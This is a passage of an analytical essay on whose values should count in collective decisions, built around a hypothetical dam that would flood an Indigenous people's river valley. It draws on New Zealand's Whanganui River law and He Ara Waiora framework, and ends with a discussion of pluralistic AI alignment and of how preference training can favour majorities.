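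Votes at other pueblos also showed large minorities. In 2016 Isleta Pueblo's members voted 775 to 554 to lower the Isleta ancestry required for membership from a half to a quarter, according to the unofficial count in *Isleta Pueblo set to change blood quantum standard after vote* (Indianz.com, 2016). It would be misleading to report either position as what Isleta people think. The Harvard Kennedy School's *Project Tiwahu* describes a slower approach that Ysleta del Sur Pueblo took to its own citizenship rules. Its council ordered a census of descendants, studied what different rules would cost, and held four community meetings over two years. This process gives an outsider much better evidence of what members think than a statement from their leaders would.

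An official can usually avoid the problem by being more exact. She could say, "The council opposes the dam, and so do 80 of its 100 members." She can check that claim, and it doesn't hide the other 20. The elder can still argue that those 20 are mistaken about their own good, as long as her argument is about them as individuals.

Counting members is not enough if the membership rule is in dispute. Suppose 11 of the 900 people the official lists as townspeople grew up by the river and have cared for it all their lives, but the people's council doesn't recognise them as members because their mothers married out. If each of them would lose 10 instead of gaining 1, the total falls by 121, from a surplus of 120 to a deficit of 1. The official can count these losses without telling the council whom to admit, since losing the river is bad for someone who loves it whether or not the council recognises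 her.

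## Rules for deciding whose values count

The official can count what those 11 people would lose without giving any of them a vote on the dam. A theory of well-being, even one that everybody accepted, would therefore leave much of the decision open. She would still have four questions to answer:

1. Who has standing, meaning a recognised claim to take part in the decision or contest it, beyond being consulted?
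2. Should she count people's preferences, their well-being, or their judgements about what is right?
3. How should she combine these inputs into one decision?
4. Who may reopen the decision later?

If an inquiry into a proposed dam invites an Indigenous elder to speak and then decides without her, it has only consulted her. She has standing if the dam needs her people's agreement, or if she can challenge it in court. Those who can't speak for themselves can also have standing, since courts already hear claims on behalf of infants and companies.

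Even if everyone has standing, the result can depend on whether the official counts people's well-being or their judgments about what the region ought to do. A townsman may gain from cheaper power and still judge it wrong to flood another people's graves. The table for the dam case records his well-being as +1, but he would vote against the dam if asked what the region ought to do. If 421 of the 900 townspeople voted as he does, the dam would lose by 501 to 499, although it would still produce a well-being surplus of 120.

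The power to reopen a decision matters more to the river people than to the town. If the region refuses the dam this year, the power company can apply again next year, but nobody can restore the valley once it is flooded. A rule that lets either side demand a new vote every year therefore favors the company, even though it applies equally to both, because the company has to win only once.

### The dam case under six rules

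Adding up gains and losses would favour the dam by 120. Other ways of combining the same inputs give different results.

| Rule | Whose claims decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Each adult's, equally | The dam goes ahead, 920 to 80 |
| Priority to the worst off | Those of the people who would fare worst | No dam |
| One vote for each people | The town's and the river people's, as bodies | Deadlock, 1 to 1 |
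| Free, prior and informed consent | The river people's | No dam, if they decide by majority |
| Divided jurisdiction | Those of whoever governs the matter | Depends on who governs the valley |
| Bargaining | Those of anyone who can make or refuse a deal | Perhaps a smaller dam |

**Headcount** gives each person an equal vote, regardless of how much they stand to lose. A townsman who would save a little on his bill has the same vote as a woman whose parents' graves would be flooded. The rule is attractive because nobody has to measure her grief or compare it with his savings.

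**Priority to the worst off** rules out the dam because the 80 opponents lose the most, and the priority need not be large. Gains total 920 and losses 800, so the dam fails if a unit of loss counts for more than 1.15 units of gain. Under the strictest version, only the position of whoever ends up worst off matters, so the number of people who gain is irrelevant. But the table shows only changes, not how well off anyone was before. If some townspeople are so poor that they would be worse off than any of the 80 even with the dam, the strict rule would favor building it for their sake. It might also favor building it if the official measured only income, since compensation could leave the 80 richer.

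**One vote for each people** produces a tie, which leaves things as they are. The river keeps flowing, so the dam's opponents win in practice. If the dam already stood and the river people wanted it removed, a tie would keep it standing. Someone also has to decide which groups are peoples. A second Indigenous people living downstream could break the tie, and so could a community of immigrants in the town if it qualified.

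**Free, prior and informed consent** is the standard that a people must be asked for its consent, with full information and no pressure, before a project that affects it begins. Its best-known source is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 10 forbids relocating a people without such consent. Article 32 is weaker, because it requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent before approving a project on a people's land. Some governments conclude that they must seek consent but may go ahead without it. The declaration is not a treaty, so its force in a particular country depends largely on that country's own law.

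Suppose the dam requires the river people's consent, and they vote against it 80 to 20. The members who want the dam lose, as some members would under any rule that lets a people decide as one. To get a majority, the company would need to win over 31 of the 80. An offer of jobs might be legitimate, but consent isn't free if the government withholds a clinic until the people agree. A company that may ask every year until they agree has a large advantage, so it would be fairer to let a refusal stand for perhaps ten years, and to require two votes some time apart before anyone floods the valley.

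**Divided jurisdiction** gives each government different matters to decide. If the river people govern the valley and the town governs its power supply, the town may buy electricity from any source except a dam in that valley. If the regional assembly governs all waterways, it may approve the dam by majority vote. If the river people control the land and the assembly controls the water, the dam needs approval from both. Divided jurisdiction works well once the parties agree on who governs what, but the parties in the dam case disagree about this.

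Through **bargaining**, the two sides could find an option that the other rules leave out. Suppose engineers can build a smaller dam upstream that spares the graves and the best fishing ground. Each of the 920 people who want a dam would gain 0.6 instead of 1, and each of the 80 opponents would lose 2 instead of 10.

Whether the two sides agree on the smaller dam depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the town can impose the full dam, it has no reason to settle for a gain of 0.6 per supporter. If the river people can refuse any dam, the 80 opponents have no reason to accept a loss of 2 each unless the town offers something they value more, such as the return of other land. If a court will decide, and both sides think the full dam has a probability *p* of going ahead, each supporter expects to gain *p* by fighting on, and each opponent expects to lose 10*p*. The supporters do better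 with the smaller dam if *p* is below 0.6, and the opponents do better with it if *p* is above 0.2. At 0.4, for example, an opponent expects to lose 4 in court and 2 in a settlement.

When the law is uncertain, the two sides can strike a deal, but its terms will favour whoever has the stronger legal position. Bargaining preserves the existing distribution of power without giving any reason to think it fair. It also assumes that the opponents can accept a partial loss, which someone who thinks any dam would break her tie to the river cannot do.

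### The regress argument

Headcount and priority to the worst off treat individual adults as the units. One vote for each people treats peoples as the units, and so does free, prior and informed consent, even though members may vote within the people. The town and the river people disagree about which unit should have the last word. A critic can therefore argue that choosing a rule already takes a side:

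1. People who disagree about whose values count need a rule to settle the matter.
2. Every such rule gives the deciding claims to individuals, to peoples, or to some mixture of the two.
3. Who should have the deciding claims is part of what these people disagree about.
4. So every rule favours one side, and a further rule for choosing between rules would have the same problem.

For instance, the region could hold a referendum on which rule to use, and the 900 townspeople could vote for headcount. Or each people could have one vote on the question, which would end in a second deadlock. Mixed rules also depend on an earlier choice about whose votes count. Switzerland requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons to change its constitution, but anyone designing a rule like that has to decide which bodies count as cantons and explain why a majority of each is enough.

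New Zealand's history suggests that the choice between groups and individuals as the unit can matter as much as any later vote. *Apology for ‘immense harm’ as Whanganui iwi sign landmark deal* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that the Crown (the New Zealand state) apologised to the *hapū* (subtribes) of Whanganui. The Crown admitted that it had imposed laws that turned collective land into individual holdings, and that this had sped up the loss of land and undermined the tribes' own structures. The laws let a buyer approach owners one at a time, where he had previously needed the agreement of a group. An official of the period could have called individual title neutral, since it treated each owner alike.

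The regress argument shows that no rule is neutral, but not that all rules are equally fair. A rule that lets a larger group take whatever it wants from a smaller one is worse than a rule that doesn't, and a person can give reasons for thinking so even though neither rule is neutral.

The argument also makes the two sides look further apart than they need to be, because they can disagree about the unit of *moral concern* (who ultimately matters) and still agree about the unit of *decision* (who votes). Someone can think that only individuals matter and still want the river people to decide as a people, because individuals in a permanent minority have no other protection. Murphy's case for self-determination is largely of this kind. A liberal who accepts it can support a veto for the river people without giving up normative individualism.

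### Rawls's overlapping consensus and narrower agreements

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a society could stay just and stable when its citizens hold religions and philosophies that will never converge. His answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens accept the same political principles for different reasons, drawn from their own wider beliefs. A Catholic and an atheist might both support freedom of conscience, the Catholic because she believes faith must be free and the atheist because she wants to be left alone.

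Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it. In an overlapping consensus, people accept the principles on moral grounds, so they would keep to them even if they became powerful enough to ignore them. In the dam case, an agreement to protect the valley is a truce if the townspeople keep it only because they fear a long court case, and part of a consensus if they would still keep it once a court case became unlikely.

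This only partly answers the regress argument. Rawls's principles are for free and equal citizens of one society, and he expected agreement only among "reasonable" views, whose holders already accept fair terms of cooperation with other citizens as free and equal. Some of the river people may deny that they belong to the same society as the town, and may see themselves as a separate people whose government never agreed to join it. An appeal to consensus among citizens would then assume the shared citizenship that they dispute.

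The townspeople and the river people could leave principles of justice aside and agree on a single rule, each for their own reasons. For example, they could agree that nobody may flood a burial ground without the descendants' consent. The townspeople can accept this rule because they would want the same protection for their own cemetery, and the river people because the dead are still their relatives. Neither group has to adopt the other's account of a good life or hold any particular belief about the river.

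Such a rule is reliable only in the cases its wording covers. If the company proposed to divert water upstream without touching any graves, the townspeople would see no breach, but the river people might see an ancestor growing weaker. The rule doesn't settle this case, so the two groups have to go back to their different reasons for accepting it or let somebody interpret it for both of them. The interpreter would have much of the power, so the terms for reopening an agreement deserve as much care as the agreement itself.

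### Treaties and prior sovereignty

Indigenous peoples often argue for a right to decide without mentioning well-being. The introduction to the edited collection *Restoring Indigenous Self-Determination* (Woons, 2014) lists grounds they give, including an inherent authority to govern themselves, sovereignty that existed before the state, and historical agreements. A woman who owns a house doesn't have to prove she would be happier in it than a buyer. Similarly, if the valley belongs to the river people, or a treaty reserves its government to them, they don't have to show that their loss is greater than 920.

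The main example in New Zealand is the Treaty of Waitangi, or *Te Tiriti o Waitangi*, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The English text says the chiefs ceded sovereignty, while the Māori text gives the Crown *kāwanatanga* (governorship) and promises the chiefs *tino rangatiratanga*, roughly full authority over their lands and other treasured things. At the signing of a land settlement in May 2026, the Whanganui negotiator Kahurangi Simon told the minister that her people's ancestors had not signed away their mana. According to Te Ao Māori News, she said they had expected "relationship, reciprocity and the protection of rangatiratanga". Her complaint is about broken promises, so it would stand even if every descendant were now rich and content.

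A treaty-based claim handles the regress argument better than it first seems to. It treats peoples as units, but a state that signed a treaty with a people has already accepted that people as a party, so it can't object that the unit is arbitrary. The unit comes from the treaty both sides made rather than from a philosopher's theory.

Claims based on prior sovereignty lack that advantage, because the state never signed anything. The people can say that they governed the valley first and never agreed to stop. The usual reply is that states exist now and millions of people depend on them. Article 3 of the UN declaration recognises Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination, but article 46 rules out any reading that would break up a sovereign state. Woons thinks article 46 limits what a people can gain from article 3 when the two conflict, and he questions whether the state should be judging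 such claims at all.

Relying on treaties has other limits. Many peoples have no treaty, and their claims are surely no weaker for it. A treaty written in two languages can promise different things in each, and the state's own courts usually decide which promise counts. Treaties also establish who decides, but not what they should decide. Authority over a valley can hardly mean that other people's needs never matter. If the town had no other way to heat its hospital, most people would think the river people owed it an answer, even if the final decision were theirs.

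Well-being still matters in these arguments because treaties usually protect something people need, which is why breaking them did so much damage. But a people with a treaty doesn't have to win a comparison of well-being before it gets a say.

### The Treasury's Living Standards Framework and He Ara Waiora

New Zealand has tried to give Māori values a place in government by changing what officials measure. The Treasury, which advises ministers on the budget, has developed its Living Standards Framework since 2011. The 2021 version has three levels: twelve areas of life that matter to people, six kinds of institution that safeguard them, and five forms of wealth that sustain them. Amartya Sen's work influenced the framework, but Hall (2019), in *New Zealand’s Living Standards Framework*, found that the version in use at the time gave freedom far less importance than Sen does. That version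 sorted the sources of future well-being into "capitals", which makes it easy for officials to value education or a river mainly for what it produces.

He Ara Waiora, the Māori framework that the Treasury set alongside its own, began in work on tax reform. Hinerangi Raumati, a member of the government's Tax Working Group, held 15 meetings with Māori organisations across the North Island (McMeeking, Kururangi and Kahi, *He Ara Waiora*, 2019). The first version put human well-being at its centre and connected it to the Treasury's four capitals. Participants later decided that this was too thin to represent a Māori view. The second version puts spirit at the centre and treats the well-being of the environment as "independent of, and prior to, human wellbeing". An official using this version in the dam case would have to give the river its own row.

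Besides identity and belonging, OECD's *New Zealand’s He Ara Waiora Framework* lists two more kinds of mana that people need, both as individuals and as communities: the ability to pursue a life they value, and enough resources to do so. Individual choice therefore has some place in the framework. The framework also has principles for how officials should behave, such as understanding the lives of the people a policy affects and building relationships with them.

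The New Zealand Treasury kept the two frameworks separate to maintain the integrity of the Māori perspective and to keep the main framework simple, according to its *The 2021 Living Standards Framework* (2021). The Office of the Auditor-General's *The Treasury's approach to reporting New Zealand's well-being* says that using both recognises that there is no single agreed way to think about well-being. Using both is close to what conceptual pluralists recommend, and it has the same weakness. An adviser might report that the dam does well on income and badly on the natural world and ancestral identity, but neither framework has a rule for what a minister should do next.

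Māori experts had a large part in writing the He Ara Waiora framework, and a group of Māori thought leaders, Ngā Pūkenga, advises the Treasury on it, but only officials and ministers have power over the decisions that follow. Māori who took part in the consultations consistently wanted the framework to apply to all Crown policy, but McMeeking and colleagues note that the Treasury did not take that position. On the form for funding bids in the 2024 budget, the New Zealand Government told agencies that they "may wish to reference" the framework's principles when describing whom they had consulted, so using the framework was optional, at least in that part of the form.

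Participants also predicted a "performance gap", in which officials would praise the values and then decide by whatever criteria were easier to apply. The limited evidence on effects gives this prediction some support. In 2022 the Treasury published *Te Tai Waiora*, its first report on national well-being, which drew on both frameworks. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Realising the objectives of Te Tai Waiora* found one change that the government attributed to the report. The government had made "slight revisions" to its 2023 budget objectives, giving more weight to young people's literacy, numeracy and mental health. Officials also said the work had broadened their thinking. But the Productivity Commission, a government research body, observed that the well-being approach concentrated on measurement and was poorly integrated into public management. The Auditor-General did not credit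 He Ara Waiora in particular with changing any budget decision.

New Zealand has repealed the legal duty behind this work. The *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020* required the Treasury to publish a well-being report, and the Treasury was likely to produce a second one in 2026. The *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* removed that requirement from 1 July 2026, along with the government's duty to state well-being objectives in its fiscal strategy. The New Zealand Government's *Regulatory Impact Statement Public Finance Act Amendment Bill Strengthening Fiscal Responsibility* (2025) had argued that the report duplicated other work and covered issues beyond the Treasury's fiscal role. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, said that a strong economy and better public services advance well-being, according to the National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026).

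Repealing those duties doesn't stop the Treasury from using either framework, and in August 2024 it had published a handbook to help officials apply He Ara Waiora. But governments no longer have a statutory duty to publish well-being objectives. Willis's argument is also less neutral than it sounds, because if a strong economy is enough for well-being, the official in the dam case can leave out the rows for the river and the ancestors, and so adopt the townspeople's theory without discussing it.

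### The Whanganui River as a legal person

The 2017 Te Awa Tupua Act changed who has standing by making the Whanganui River a legal person. Te Awa Tupua is the river understood as one living whole from the mountains to the sea, including its physical and spiritual elements. Two guardians, who share a role called *Te Pou Tupua*, speak and act on its behalf. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one and the Crown nominates the other. Tribes, councils, businesses and environmental groups also work on plans for the river in a strategy group.

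The Act requires officials to take the river's status and values into account when they make decisions that affect it. But the councils and ministers who made those decisions before 2017 still make most of them, and the Act did not change private property rights or existing water rights. Since the 1970s a hydroelectric scheme has diverted water from the river's headwaters, and the Act did not end the diversion. Under a law like this one, an opponent of the invented dam would gain a powerful ally, because the river's representatives could object in its name and go to court. But the representatives could not veto the dam themselves.

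In *The limits of legal personhood*, Hemopereki Simon (2026) thinks this makes the Act a form of "managed inclusion". He argues that the Act praises Māori ideas but leaves the final say with the state. He also argues that a river is still under human control if it can act only through officially appointed people. He wants the Crown to return authority to Māori and to let Māori knowledge form the basis of law.

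The objection about human representatives is weaker than the objection about authority. A river needs people to speak for it under any legal system, including a Māori one, so the important questions are who chooses them and what they can do. Simon is largely right on that point, since the tribes choose only one of the two representatives and neither representative can overrule a council. A defender of the Act could answer that the tribes negotiated these terms and got recognition that no New Zealand river had before. Simon's criticism and this defence can both be true, because people with poor alternatives often accept the best deal available, as in the bargaining example.

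Early research points to changes in attitude more than in particular decisions. Te Ao Māori News' *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River’s legal personhood* (2026) reports on five months of fieldwork by Raffaele Sindoni, a doctoral student who interviewed about 40 people, including hapū leaders, farmers, councillors and Members of Parliament. He found a "slow cultural shift" in how people relate to the river. Local officials were reconsidering their obligations to it, and some non-Māori farmers were rethinking how they use land and water, a few of them reluctantly. Sindoni calls these findings preliminary. Interviews with people close to the river can't show how much of the shift would have happened without the Act, because attitudes to rivers may have been changing elsewhere too.

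The Waikato River, farther north, is protected differently. The tribes and the Crown agreed on a vision for restoring the river and put it into settlement legislation, and the regional council must give effect to it in its plans. When the council proposed new limits on pollution, farming and industry groups appealed, and the case took almost a decade. In 2026 the Environment Court largely upheld the council's plan and confirmed the vision as the main framework for restoring the river, according to Te Ao Māori News' *River iwi celebrate landmark victory after more than a decade* (2026). Farmers will have to identify and manage the risks their land poses to the water. The court also warned that moving too fast could undermine the plan, and it is too early to tell whether the plan will improve the river's health. Still, the agreed vision has led to specific duties for farmers, and a similar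 connection is harder to find on the Whanganui. This suggests that a duty binding other decision-makers may achieve more than naming a river a legal person.

The 2017 river Act remained in force in 2026. That September, Parliament passed a separate settlement of Whanganui land claims, with $45.5 million in redress and the transfer of 27 culturally significant sites (Te Ao Māori News, *‘Generations of hurt’*, 2026). An ordinary majority in Parliament could repeal either law, just as it repealed the well-being duties after six years. But the government had made the commitment to those duties only to itself, while the river Act carries out a deed that the Crown signed with Whanganui Māori in 2014. Repealing the Act would break an agreement with another party, which has representatives and lawyers and would remember the breach.

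## Whose values an AI system should serve

The 2017 river Act binds one government, which had to negotiate with the tribes along one river. The company that trains an AI assistant decides how it answers people in almost every country, unless they know how to ask for something different. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than a billion people use such systems each month. In the dam case, the official, the power company and the river people's council could all ask the same assistant whether the region should build the dam, and its answer would have to depend on somebody's idea of a good life.

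In AI research, "alignment" means making a system act as people intend, or in keeping with human values. The central question is what a system should be aligned to, and with whom. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, trace it to a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, adds that a system can only be aligned *enough, for somebody, at some cost*. He borrows a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. An AI system has many principals, including its developer, its users and the people its output affects, and LaCroix expects their conflicts to get worse as companies offer more general systems to more varied populations. If the official consults an assistant about the dam, she is its user, but the 80 opponents, who may never have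 used an assistant, have more at stake.

### How averaging favours the majority

Assistants run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then shape the answers, often through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly. In a common version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*:

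P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Suppose all 1,000 adults in the region compare an answer that recommends the dam with one that opposes it, and each picks the answer she agrees with. The dam wins by 920 to 80, so the gap in scores is ln(920/80), or about 2.4. An assistant that always gives the higher-scoring answer will recommend the dam every time, not 92 per cent of the time. In practice, developers usually limit how far training can move the model, so it may still give the minority's answer, but less often. Like a headcount, the scores also don't measure how much each person stands to lose.

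In practice, raters seldom come from the region in question. Peter and Devlin note that the OpenAI researchers who popularised training on human ratings said openly that their model reflected their own preferences and those of the people they paid to rate answers. Peter and Devlin also cite evidence that this training makes a model's answers less varied.

Few researchers seem to say whose values they are using. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers, and sorted them by number of citations. They kept 94 that were mainly about value alignment, and at least two team members read each one.

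| What the papers did | Share of papers | How often readers agreed on this question |
|---|---|---|
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Used preferences to stand for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Maximised some measure of utility | 87% | 84.2% |
| Named no particular group whose values to follow | 91% | 80.1% |
| Neither defined nor described values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Described values thinly, without their social setting | 66% | 52.8% |
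| Treated values as unchanging | 53% | 51.0% |

The bottom two rows are weak evidence, because the readers agreed little more often than chance would predict. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85 per cent, but the rates they list for their 15 questions average about 70. The sample also favours papers that use preferences, because it was drawn from papers that cite four starting papers, three of which are about training on human preferences or feedback. It ends in 2024, so it misses recent work. The finding that most papers name no particular group is better supported, because the readers agreed fairly well on that question. Without that information, people who read this research usually can't tell whether anyone like the river people had a part in it.

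### Defaults in Hawaiʻi's classrooms

Two small studies of teachers in Hawaiʻi show what it is like to use an AI system with someone else's defaults. Public schools there must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and 22 of them have programmes taught mainly in Hawaiian. For *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15 educators at schools with these programmes and interviewed four.

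The teachers had good reason to want help. One said that she and her colleagues took about six weeks to build a set of lessons with Hawaiian content, and 14 of the 15 people surveyed found it very or extremely hard to find culturally suitable computer-science materials in Hawaiian. But one teacher found that ChatGPT described colonisation positively. A technology educator got suitable answers only after she asked for them "from an Indigenous Hawaiian epistemology" (a Hawaiian way of knowing). She said this perspective "shouldn't have to be requested separately", and thought it strange that a request in Hawaiian returned a Western one.

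*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four one-hour workshops held in March 2025 with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu. All but one had used AI, and 15 had used it for teaching. The researchers showed them a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, which an AI system had written for children in Honolulu. Some teachers found it shallow, and even offensive, because of the part pineapple plantations played in colonisation. They would have preferred a puzzle about *kalo* (taro), which their pupils know. Another teacher had asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for her class and noticed that it had mixed up two stories about Maui.

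The educators then designed tools to check where an AI's answer came from, whether its story was Western or Native Hawaiian, and whether it contained anything harmful. Ordinary software can list sources, but the educators wanted the *genealogy* of the knowledge, because tracing lines of descent is central to Hawaiian practice. Zhao and colleagues conclude that communities should do this checking together and help decide what counts as a fault.

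Neither study measures how often these faults occur. The workshops opened with a presentation that covered bias, and the examples came from systems available in March 2025, so newer ones may do better. The studies also share three authors, so they are not fully independent. But the extra request for a Hawaiian perspective points to a problem that better facts alone would not solve. People whose views differ from the default have to know that they should ask for a suitable answer, and how to ask for it, while others get one without asking.

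### Representing the range of values

Developers could try to represent people's differing values instead of averaging them, an approach called *pluralistic alignment*. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) explain three forms of it that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. One form, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate.

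| Form | What the system does | What it would tell the official about the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable answers | Some people put cheaper power first, while others hold that nothing can replace a people's tie to its river |
| Steerable | Adopts a perspective when someone asks for it | The case as the council would put it, or as the town would |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population hold it | "Build it" in 92 conversations out of 100, and "don't" in the other eight |

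The Overton answer is probably the most useful to an official who has to hear everyone, though she must still decide what to do. The steerable answer helps her only if she knows which perspectives exist. The distributional answer suits a researcher simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to advise one person, because an official who asks once will probably not hear the opponents' view.

Somebody also has to choose which population the assistant represents, since accurate representation gives different results for different populations. In the region, 8 per cent of adults oppose the dam. If the town and the river people are given equal weight as groups, the figure rises to 40 per cent, because 80 per cent of the river people oppose the dam and nobody in the town does. If the population were a country of ten million where nobody else objected, the assistant would oppose the dam in about one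 conversation in 125,000.

Deciding whose values count is the most serious difficulty for pluralistic alignment. The talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* points out that developers have to decide what they mean by values, whom to ask, how to measure the answers, and how to resolve conflicts. They also need to show that each choice is legitimate, which published projects seldom do. The talk warns of "pluralistic washings", in which developers add some general perspectives without addressing these questions. The regress argument about decision rules applies here too, since no choice of whom to ask is neutral.

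Existing projects are also narrower than the word "pluralistic" suggests. Peter and Devlin discuss one that collected the preferences of 1,500 English speakers, another that gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans, and a third that held detailed discussions with 44 people. Participants could give their views but had no power over the finished model. Choosing 1,500 people openly is arguably better than using an unnamed pool of paid raters, which is a reason to prefer these methods to simple averaging. But it doesn't show that the river people would have any influence.

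### Fixing an objective floor

Kazeev and Phan raise a different objection in their paper, subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws". They point out that an AI system that represents people's values faithfully will represent the harmful ones too. They cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly. A system that reproduced every group's usual view of women or outsiders, they argue, would offer a range of prejudices instead of removing prejudice.

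Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no population's preferences can lower. The system should aim at competence, which means understanding a problem well enough to help solve it, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers may not relax these limits to make an answer more helpful, and if no useful answer respects all three, the system should decline. Within these limits, the system can adapt freely, for example by following local conventions on dates or forms of address, or by giving different advice where reasonable people rank values differently. Kazeev and Phan list "growth versus conservation" and individualism versus collectivism among these legitimate trade-offs.

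An assistant built this way would give the official an accurate estimate of how much power the dam would produce and how much land it would flood. It would tell her if her forecast was too optimistic, even if she didn't want to hear it, and it would refuse to help her hide a survey of the graves. Much like an Overton system, it would set out the reasonable views on whether the power is worth the loss. The floor makes the advice more trustworthy but doesn't settle the choice between the town and the river people.

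Critics of this proposal say that the floor is a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that each item can be checked against something other than popularity. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on what the system represents as true, and lawfulness on whether authorities apply rules predictably and impersonally.

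This reply works well for the power forecast, which anyone can later compare with the electricity the dam produces, but less well for the claim that the river is an ancestor. If the developer tests accuracy against natural science, the assistant may correct an elder who makes that claim. If the developer classes the claim as part of a worldview, the accuracy rule doesn't apply. Either way, the developer takes a position on values that rest on disputed beliefs. The test of lawfulness raises a similar problem. A people whose law assigns duties by descent might fail a test of impersonality even if all its members know and follow the rules.

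The floor also seems to omit a moral commitment that its defenders rely on. Kazeev and Phan mention caste segregation and domestic violence to show why AI systems need a floor, but none of their four items is about equality or cruelty. Accuracy helps by ruling out false claims about the effects of beating children. But someone who defends caste segregation without saying anything false, in a place where the law allows it, breaks none of the three limits. To exclude that position, a developer needs to commit to people's equal standing and defend that commitment as a moral one.

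Kazeev and Phan's evidence about what people value is also uneven. They report that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people often get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. This shows that people think the practice is common, not that they approve of it. The same survey found that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon thought taking a bribe was never justifiable, which is better evidence of their attitudes. But Kazeev and Phan call these attitudes rational adaptations to corrupt institutions, so an assistant that treated them as the culture's considered values would repeat the mistake about adaptive preferences.

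### Letting users and communities choose

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think alignment research has focused too much on preventing harm. They want AI systems to support human and ecological flourishing as well. They propose letting users and communities decide which goals a system pursues for them, since people disagree about what flourishing is. They also favour *polycentric* governance, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single company or moral theory.

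Their main worry is paternalism. A system that nudges people towards a better life may rely on hidden assumptions about what is better. They distinguish guidance a person has consented to, such as help keeping to goals she has set herself, from guidance towards goals that someone else sets for her. A Yawuru woman could ask an assistant to help her fit cultural activities around a 40-hour job, but the assistant should not tell her to value the job less or more.

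In the dam case, the river people's council could run an assistant that treats the river as a relative and assesses how a proposal would affect that relationship. The town could run one that compares household costs. Each assistant would give its users advice that made sense to them, and nobody would have to restate their values in someone else's terms. Conceptual pluralists would find this attractive because each concept of well-being would be used in its own setting.

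But both communities have a stake in the same valley. The council's assistant says no and the town's says yes, so the official still has to choose between them or choose whose assistant to consult. Separate systems work for decisions each community can make alone, such as how to teach its children's history. For shared decisions, they may make agreement harder if each side hears only arguments based on its own account of a good life. The two systems could help if each explained its reasons to the other side, but the parties would still need a rule for deciding.

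Laukkonen and colleagues want both individuals and communities to keep control, but these aims can conflict. Suppose the young carpenter who wants the dam uses the council's assistant. If the council only sets the default and he can change it, this resembles what Kymlicka calls an external protection, because it shields the people from a distant company's assumptions. If the council prevents him from hearing the case for the dam, it imposes what Kymlicka calls an internal restriction.

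Communities also need the means to choose. Peter and Devlin note that models whose internal settings anyone can download are easier to adapt to a particular group. They also think the right approach depends on the use, and contrast a chatbot that advises voters with a character in a video game. Even with a downloadable model, a people with few speakers and little money may be unable to build or check its own system. Unless somebody pays for that work, the freedom to choose will mostly benefit groups that already have engineers.

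### Giving affected people authority over the categories

Even a people with its own settings may have to work within categories that someone else designed. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) treats this as a central problem for pluralistic alignment. It uses "ontology" to mean a system's working assumptions about what exists, what it can measure and what counts as evidence. If the official's software lists the river only as a water resource, with a box for "cultural impact", the river people cannot record harm to the river as harm to a relative.

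Mushkani calls it *ontological flattening* when a system turns a contested or local meaning into a fixed category, disagreement about that meaning disappears from the record, and the people affected have no real power to change the category. Every computer model has to simplify, so simplifying is not always flattening. It is acceptable if the developers limit the system's uses, explain their categories, record dissent, and let affected people seek changes. He therefore distinguishes *outcome pluralism*, in which the system gives varied answers, from *procedural pluralism*, in which affected people share authority over how the system works.

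His clearest example is a project to generate images of inclusive public spaces. Thirty community organisations took part over two years, and participants proposed 634 concepts. Workshops reduced these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs drawn from 13,462 images, and trained an image model on the results.

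People preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse, but the process lost information. On average, each criterion stood for more than a hundred concepts. The training method needed a winner for each pair, so the majority vote decided it. If five people had judged a pair, a three-to-two vote would have produced the same winner as a unanimous one. In many comparisons neither image was preferred, which might have meant that the images were equally good, that people disagreed, or that a picture couldn't show what mattered. Mushkani suggests keeping the criteria separate in training and reporting the neutral answers.

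He also discusses two other projects:

- **Rating streets.** Researchers interviewed 28 people, and 12 raters judged 60 locations on 20 streets. A model trained on their ratings then scored about 45,000 street images. Participants had connected inclusivity with acceptance and belonging, but a model that sees only pictures can shift it towards how a street looks.
- **Testing models against local people.** Twelve participants described 100 urban scenes on 30 dimensions, and the researchers compared seven AI models with them. The models' average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, but on some dimensions the participants themselves disagreed more than chance would predict. A low score there doesn't show that the model was wrong, because there was no settled answer for it to match.

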